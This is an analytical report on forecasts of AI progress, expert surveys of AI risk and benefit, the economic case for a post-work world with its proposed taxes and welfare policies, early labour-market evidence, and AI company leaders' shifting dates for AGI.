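In June 2025 the Institute began a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies.

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only about half of the variation.

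The Institute initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the Institute had asked a different question: what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though they are sure most panellists will choose a slower scenario. The Institute has since corrected its wording.

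The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and this time the Institute asked for a probability. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047. Without the condition, the experts' probability for every year is lower.

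| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance with no condition (multiplied by 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, the experts' unconditional median is about 2057.

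This is only approximate, because the median of a group's answers to one question may belong to a different person from the median on another. Three invented experts show how the calculation can go wrong:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second expert | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Third expert | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

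Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' actual forecasts for 2050 is 30%. The error disappears if the experts who think AGI is less likely also expect it later, which seems plausible for most of the panel. To settle this, the Institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

The panel also forecast where AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and changes as large as the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of these respondents stayed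 within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

### What the panel expects AI to do

The panel's next two rounds covered AI's potential harms and benefits. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on the pace of AI progress up to 2030.

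| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. These figures don't measure loss of control itself. People could lose their influence gradually and comfortably, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and this would not count if nobody died.

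The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters, who had been less worried than the experts in 2022, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect less growth from AI than people who foresee abundance. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more. At a steady 5%, incomes double in 14 years instead of 35, which would be remarkable but far from enough to make everything so cheap that nobody needs a wage. Growth in poorer countries was expected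 to stay near 6% even with rapid progress, and some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

The experts forecast larger effects on health. With rapid progress, they expected Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100, ten years longer than with slow progress. They expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, compared with 1.65 million. But they expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat, partly because it has hardly changed through recent crises.

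It is a little hard to believe that an economy would grow by only 5% a year if machines could match the best people at nearly everything. The panellists may expect regulation, slow adoption or shortages of energy and land to limit growth. They may also have started from the usual 2% and adjusted it upwards without thinking through what such machines could do. The published medians are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

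### How the forecasts have turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests, and the forecasters had given the actual results low probabilities, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
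| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. One reason may be that the experts were more optimistic about technology in general, which helped them on AI but hurt them on green technology. For example, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

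Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The newer panel made similar mistakes. In October 2026 Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. The table shows his findings and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

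| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
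| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. He says his own forecasts missed partly because AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, even though it looks tiny, and another doubling or two at the same pace soon produces large numbers.

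Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that progress was fast. But he published his forecasts in advance and admits where they were wrong. A more serious problem is that developers try hard to raise scores on well-known tests, and a high score may not carry over to ordinary jobs. The revenue and work-use figures are better evidence in this respect because they record customers paying for AI and workers using it.

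Forecasters in a separate survey came closer. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median was also about right for a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low for one of computer security. Epoch AI called the forecast of 60% for simple computer tasks fairly close, then revised the result up to 72.6%. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, and the FrontierMath score had just jumped from 2% to 24%, which probably made the new trend easier to see.

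Forecasters have long underestimated AI's progress on tests while expecting too much elsewhere. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The panel's success on GDP and employment is some evidence that AI's economic effects lag behind its abilities. But it is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always predicted no change would also have got those questions right.

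These results don't show who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI test results are a good reason to distrust their late dates for AGI, but a much weaker reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate for extinction, which also depends on what people and machines do after AGI arrives. The tournament's next set of questions closes in 2030, and one of them is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

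## The argument for freedom from work since 2021

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected rich economies to grow by only about 5% in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. People who foresee abundance expect far more. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI, and robots that AI directs, learn to do the work that people now do.
2. Wages are the largest part of what most things cost to make, so prices fall.
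3. Output grows much faster, because machines can build more machines.
4. The gains reach everyone, so people can live well without a wage.

Keynes had reached a similar conclusion from compound interest, but he still expected everybody to do some work, while in the strongest modern versions of the argument nobody has to.

### The main statements

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out all four steps in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. According to the summary in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, he argued that advanced AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He gives the example of a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials from the site. The house would cost about as much as renting the robots, and robots made by other robots would be cheap to rent.

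The buyer in this example already owns the land, which robots can't make cheaper. Altman therefore proposed taxing land as well as companies. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares and landowners 2.5% of their land's value in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute both to every adult. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed both would double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman reduced this to $13,500 because the tax would lower company and land values.

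That was just above the American poverty line for a single person in 2021, so the payment would make work optional only if prices also fell a great deal, as Altman expected. The calculation doesn't depend on AGI, because values that double in a decade grow by about 7% a year, which is ordinary for shares.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman was more confident about the technology but vaguer about the money. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, but those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. The cost of intelligence would fall to near the cost of electricity. He thought whole classes of jobs would disappear but people would invent new ones, and he noted that a subsistence farmer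 of a thousand years ago would regard most present jobs as games. He called for cheap and widespread access to superintelligence but proposed no tax or dividend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about health and science. He predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and hoped, less confidently, that poor countries might grow by 20% a year. He expected comparative advantage to protect workers for a while, because if AI does 90% of a job, the person who does the other 10% becomes much more productive. In the long run, he thought AI would become so capable and cheap that this protection would end, and that a basic income could be only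 a small part of the answer.

Elon Musk has made the most far-reaching predictions. According to Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter*, he said in 2023 that "there will come a point where no job is needed", although people could still have one for personal satisfaction. He has since predicted a "universal high income", which he calls "high" to distinguish it from the modest basic income that others propose. In November 2025 he said work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He has explained much less than Altman did about how people would receive the money.

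The newest statements come from the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started in 2026 for essays about a world with AGI. The institute publishes them with a disclaimer that they are not Google's official view. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that people must not only avert an apocalypse but also decide which changes they want from AGI. Mindful of the failed utopias of the twentieth century, he calls for a pragmatic and humble utopianism. The institute's economists are more interested in whether the gains from AGI would reach workers at all.

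### How fast the economy could grow

Economists' estimates of the economic gains from AI differ widely because they assume AI with different capabilities. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, gave one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that about 20% of work tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of the labour cost of such tasks, or 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

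This method is reasonable for estimating the effect of a modest tool, but its inputs are outdated. The savings came from experiments with chatbots from 2023 or earlier, and the 23% came from a computer vision study. Acemoglu also left out new products and faster science. The formula works only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of everything by 90%, the same inputs could produce ten times as much, but the formula would give a gain of only 90%.

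Models of explosive growth assume machines that can do every job. Today, if a country doubled its machines and buildings but kept the same workforce, output would rise by roughly a third, because there would be too few people to use them. If the machines could do the workers' jobs too, doubling them would double output. The economy could then reinvest the extra output and grow about as fast as its machines could copy themselves, or faster if AI researchers kept improving the designs.

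In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used such models to argue that world output could grow by 30% a year, and gave this more than a 10% chance of happening this century. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified. They have since founded a company that aims to automate work, so they now have a stake in the subject.

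Acemoglu and Davidson could both be right, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of chatbots over ten years and Davidson estimated the effect of machines that can do everything. The important question is how much work AI will leave to people before such machines exist.

### The tasks that hold growth back

Suppose a building project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does 90 hours' worth instantly and for free. People still have to do the other 10 hours, so the same workforce can finish at most ten times as many buildings. If AI did 99 hours' worth, the limit would be a hundred times as many. The last few tasks therefore limit output far more than their share of today's work suggests.

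The same thing happens across an economy. As farming became more productive, food became cheap and people spent a smaller share of their income on it, while services that improved slowly, such as haircuts and teaching, took a larger share. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Planning permission, electrical wiring and safety trials that need months of observation could all limit growth in this way.

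Bottlenecks slow growth, but they also keep people's wages up. If a project can't go ahead without an electrician, the electrician can charge more as everything else gets cheaper. In the building example, the people who do the last 10 hours could earn up to ten times as much per hour. This is a problem for the abundance argument, because growth is fastest when people are no longer needed for anything essential, which is also when they lose their power to earn.

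### What happens to wages

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, worked out what happens after the last bottleneck in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that, with enough computing power, machines can do every economically valuable task. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from accessory work, such as some arts and hospitality, without which it can. As computing power expands:

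1. Machines take over all the bottleneck work.
2. People may keep some of the accessory work.
3. Output then grows with the amount of computing power.
4. Wages settle at the value of the computing power that would be needed to replace the worker.
5. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The fourth result follows from competition. An employer won't pay a bookkeeper $40 an hour if the computing needed to do an hour of the same work costs $5. The bookkeeper could still have a job, but at about $5 an hour. Wages would rise if computing became more valuable in other uses and fall if better algorithms let machines do the same work with less computing.

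Carlsmith's estimate that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second gives a rough idea of this ceiling. A leading AI chip performed about that many in 2025 and rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. If software ever used a chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, the ceiling for purely mental work could be a few dollars an hour. Nobody knows whether software will become that efficient, and Yudkowsky's objection to comparing brains with computers applies too. Demand from billions of AI workers could also make chips much more expensive.

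People could earn more than the ceiling if customers want a person to do the work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement, such as a ballet. Patel replied that workers in this sector would spend some of their earnings on machine-made goods, while the machines would never buy ballet tickets. The human economy would then shrink as a share of the whole, though people who own parts of the machine economy could keep buying tickets.

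Imas finds it very surprising that labour's share of income is still near 60% after the automation since the Industrial Revolution, and he mentions research suggesting that even its apparent fall since the 1990s is an artefact of accounting. But Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, pointed out that in a sense nothing has ever been completely automated, because people helped to make the machines. The historical record therefore covers only economies in which production needed both workers and machines, so it can't show what would happen to labour's share if production no longer needed workers.

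Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, also argue that AI transforms an economy after it crosses thresholds in both competence at individual skills and coordination, meaning agents' ability to work together. Most benchmarks test only competence. In Imas's summary, AI will probably affect wages before it changes employment or the structure of markets. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect, according to Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026), an Italian account of the essay.

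### A tax that would make up the difference

As a hypothetical example, if AI tripled a country's output from 100 to 300 while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 10%, workers' total income would fall from 60 to 30.

| | Before AI | After AI, no new tax | After AI, 11% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 270 | 240 |
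| Payments from the tax | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In this example, workers' wages halve from 60 to 30, although the country's output triples from 100 to 300. A tax of about 11% on capital income (30 out of 270) would replace the lost wages and leave the owners with six times their previous income. A tax of a third would leave workers with twice their old income. Without any tax, output would have to reach 600 before the workers' 10% share equalled their old wages.

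The example assumes that the tax does no damage. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, argues from a free-market position that it would. He cites research linking higher corporate tax rates with less research spending and fewer patents, and says that higher capital gains taxes discourage investment in start-ups. This is a fair point about large taxes, but it doesn't change the example much. If the tax cut the country's output by a tenth, to 270, a rate of about 14% would still restore workers' income.

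It is unclear which governments would levy the tax. Governments can tax only what is within their jurisdiction, and most leading AI companies are in the United States or China. A country whose call centres closed because of an American company's AI would lose the wages without gaining the right to tax the profits. International cooperation is possible, since more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of it.

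Even in the country where the AI companies are based, a tax on them would need political support. In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue, like Kulveit and colleagues, that a government with an income from AI would depend less on its people, much as a government with oil income does. It would have less reason to educate them or keep them healthy, and they would have less to gain by going on strike. Drago and Laine propose guarding against AI disasters with better security technology so that nobody needs to centralise control, spreading AI that makes people more productive, and strengthening democracy before people lose their economic power.

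Concentrated ownership makes this worse. The richest tenth of American households already own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Imas suggests that ownership of companies could also become more concentrated. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising another task internally costs more than buying it from outside. If AI agents coordinate much better than people do, they could remove that limit, leaving a few enormous firms.

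One reply is that rich countries already support people who don't work. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that the solutions to inequality and insecurity already exist and that productive machines make them easier to afford. His editor observes that most Americans have no job at any given time, since there are more children, pensioners and full-time carers than one might expect. This shows that a government can pay people who don't work, but workers now fund most of these payments, and they vote for them partly because they expect to be old or ill themselves.

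Alaska is a small test of paying everyone from something other than labour. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The dividend is very popular, yet since 2016 the state's politicians have usually paid less than the original formula required because they wanted the money for other things. The example is encouraging about whether such payments can last, but less so about whether they would stay large, since politicians reduced them even though voters there still have jobs and bargaining power.

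### Eleven policies and four tests

AI companies have begun to propose policies themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper calling for a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. The paper also warned that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". Altman had named a tax rate five years earlier, but The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that the paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund. Fortune (2026) reports, however, that AI companies would provide part of the initial money.

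Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stronger measures for more severe unemployment. If unemployment reached 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment insurance, with extra help for the industries affected. If AI caused unprecedented unemployment, governments would need new taxes and might fund a basic income or share out equity. Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

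Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies for the DeepMind Institute. Their headings list four tests: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. The first is the least common in economics. A generous allowance might pass the welfare test but fail the agency test if recipients could not stop a government from withdrawing it.

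Google DeepMind researchers also wrote a longer paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, which assesses 24 policies in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. They recommend a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. They used an automated method with several agents to rate the policies. If those agents are similar AI models, their agreement adds little evidence, because they would probably share the same mistakes.

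A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment gradually as they earn more. If it guarantees $15,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets another $10,000, and someone who earns $30,000 gets nothing. This does well on durability because spending rises automatically as wages fall, so nobody has to predict how many jobs will disappear. If no American adult earned anything, the program would cost about $4 trillion a year, roughly 13% of the country's present output, or between 4% and 5% if output tripled.

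The tests favour different policies, though. Unemployment insurance is the easiest to carry out because it already exists, but it is designed for people who will find new jobs. A negative income tax would work better if they don't, but it leaves people dependent on each year's budget. Ownership gives them more power, at least if they can vote the shares and can't easily sell them, but it takes a long time to build. To pay out 10% of national output, as in the example above, a fund earning 5% a year would need assets worth two years' output. For the United States today that is about $60 trillion, which would buy most of its stock market. Norway's fund is larger than this relative to its economy, but Norway began paying into it in 1996.

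This suggests starting the ownership policies early and using cash payments in the meantime. Nicastro would not trust governments with such a fund, citing the $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans. Altman's idea of paying citizens directly in shares partly answers this objection, because officials would not choose the investments or hold all the votes.

### The transition, and the evidence so far

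Even if AI eventually makes everyone better off, many people could suffer for twenty years first. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the prediction has not yet failed.

The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent. Leicht and Ball's *Betting on Humans* reports that in its early decades wages stagnated, conditions worsened and hours grew longer, and that these problems took more than a century to resolve. In *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who regards freedom from work as a benefit, still expects that the transition could be brutal. He fears a "lost generation" of people in mid-career whose jobs vanish faster than they can retrain, and worse in poor countries with little social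 insurance. Altman answers that the world will get rich quickly enough to afford new policies. That helps only if the wealth arrives no later than the unemployment, and a new tax usually takes years, whereas firms can stop hiring in a month.

The best-known evidence that this has begun comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update, whose title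 begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the gap for young workers was 19%.

A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are unemployed, since some will have found other kinds of work. The cause may also be something other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within the same firm removes only some of this effect, because a firm short of money may cut junior programmers first.

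Other studies have found much smaller effects. The Yale Budget Lab reported in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change, and that some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. They ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both studies predate the agents now on sale. Imas told Patel that the employment rate of Americans of prime working age was higher in 2026 than at any time except the peak in 2000.

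These findings are compatible. Young people starting out in a few occupations could be badly hurt without visibly changing the average for a whole workforce, and they would probably be hurt first if firms prefer to stop hiring rather than dismiss people. The Stanford results fit less well with Imas and colleagues' prediction that wages will move first, because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the adjustment had come mostly through employment, with little change in pay. Firms may not be able to cut the pay of existing staff easily, or Imas and colleagues' model may describe more capable AI than firms have so far.

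Firms are adopting AI steadily. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This is far from the abundance Altman and Musk described in their essays, but they were mostly writing about the 2030s and machines that don't yet exist.

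### Whether people want a life without work

Goertzel thinks people have far better things to do with their lives than sell their time to an employer. Commonplace argues that work matters in itself, and that Goertzel's view treats it only as a burden, much like the standard economic model in which people want as much consumption and leisure as they can get.

There is already evidence on this, because many people live without paid work. Gabriel's *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reviews research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in rich countries, China, India and the Gulf states. How they fare depends largely on whether they chose to stop working, whether they can get the other benefits of a job elsewhere, and their social setting. Volunteering, hobbies or state-provided jobs can supply benefits such as company and a purpose. The social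 setting includes how much their neighbours value work and how good the safety net is.

Most people don't rush to stop working when they have the choice. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 a year less. Most prizes are too small to retire on, so the finding is little evidence of how people would respond to a universal high income, but it suggests that moderate payments would not lead workers to quit en masse from jobs that still needed people.

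Gabriel's finding about choice implies that how a society reaches abundance matters, as well as whether it does. An accountant who retires early on a good dividend may have the same income as one whose firm replaces her, but only the first chose to stop. Musk's promise that anyone could still have a job for personal satisfaction would help some of the people who are replaced, though it would help less if part of their satisfaction had come from being needed. Lottery winners and pensioners live among people who still go to work, and no one has yet studied a society in which nobody has to, so evidence from these groups can't show how people would fare in one.

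## What company leaders have predicted

The heads of AI companies expect AGI sooner than most researchers and forecasters do. They see new models months before the public, but they also need investors and staff to believe that progress will continue. According to 80,000 Hours, at the start of 2025 these leaders seemed to give AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2026, though it was unclear what they meant by AGI.

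The table lists dated statements by seven company leaders. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic.

| Who, and when | What the system would do | Forecast | Later revision | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Match human intelligence | 50% by 2028 | 65% before 2028, for minimal AGI (November 2026) | 2027 or 2028 |
| Huang, March 2024 | Pass any test that people take | Within five years | Nvidia executives said by September 2026 that AGI had arrived | March 2029 |
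| Musk, December 2024 | Be smarter than any one person | By the end of 2025 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Join the workforce as agents and change companies' output | "May" happen in 2025 | – | Half right |
| Amodei, 10 March 2025 | Write 90% of code | In three to six months | True "on many teams" (October 2025) | Missed on most readings |
| Amodei, 10 March 2025 | Match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | In two to four years, with 70–80% confidence | About 50% in one to three years (February 2026) | 2027 to 2029 |
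| Altman, June 2025 | Work out new insights | Likely in 2026 | – | Probably right |
| Altman, 28 October 2025 | Do AI research, first as an intern and then as a full researcher | September 2026 and March 2028 | – | OpenAI says it met the first |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Do everything the human mind can do | In five to ten years | 2028 or 2029 (August 2026) | 2028 to 2036 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Be an early form of superintelligence | In a few years | – | Not yet |
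| Clark, May 2026 | Build its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | – | Not yet |

Huang's forecast covered tests such as law and medical exams, so a system could pass them and still be unable to hold a job. Clark's milestone, as reported by The Decoder, is the start of full recursive self-improvement. Reaching it would require more skill at AI research than Huang's would, but possibly less skill in other areas.

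### How the dates have moved

Legg has changed his forecast least. In 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He still expected AGI around 2028 in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and CNA reported the same 50% estimate in September 2026.

The median of a forecast moves later as years pass without AGI, so by keeping his at 2028 for fifteen years, Legg implied that AI had advanced faster than he originally expected. Fitting a curve to the three points in his 2011 forecast and removing the years up to 2026 gives a new median in the mid-2030s. He may also have adopted an easier definition, since minimal AGI requires only what ordinary people can usually do.

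In November 2026 Legg gave a 65% chance of minimal AGI *before* 2028, 15 points higher than his earlier forecast for "by 2028." Because "by 2028" usually includes 2028 itself, he probably also brought the deadline forward by a year, to the end of 2027. The forecast may not be settled by then, because he wants people to spend months looking for a system's weak points before anyone calls it AGI.

Amodei's forecasts are easier to misread because they concern two different levels of capability. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person for an hour of conversation, which was about right. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI, which would be much more capable, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Three months later he said, without that caveat, that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than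 almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*).

Amodei was more careful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected, with 70% or 80% confidence, AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two to four years, and said people might spend the next ten years laughing at him if he was wrong.

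In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that it would arrive within two years and called it perhaps his most explicit date yet. Yet his confidence seems to have been falling. In February, according to a paraphrase by the blog gu-log (2026), he put the chance at 90% within ten years but only about 50% within one to three years, or by early 2029. In March 2025, he had given 70–80% for roughly the same deadline.

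Amodei did not present this as a retreat. He said in the same interview that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). That is a large margin for a forecast of one to three years. By September he was talking about months, according to Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (2026), but he was warning of frightening capabilities rather than giving a new date for powerful AI.

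Musk's dates have moved most often:

| When he said it | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than all people combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Within five years ("vastly smarter than humans") | – |
| March 2024 | 2025 | By 2029 |
| December 2024 | By the end of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026 | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

Asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, Elon Musk answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). In 2022 he had given a later date, saying he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and that forecast is still open. But between the end of 2024 and January 2026, his date for AI smarter than any one person moved one or two years later, and his date for AI smarter than everyone moved about three years later. Because these dates moved as fast as time passed,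 they give almost no information about when such AI will arrive.

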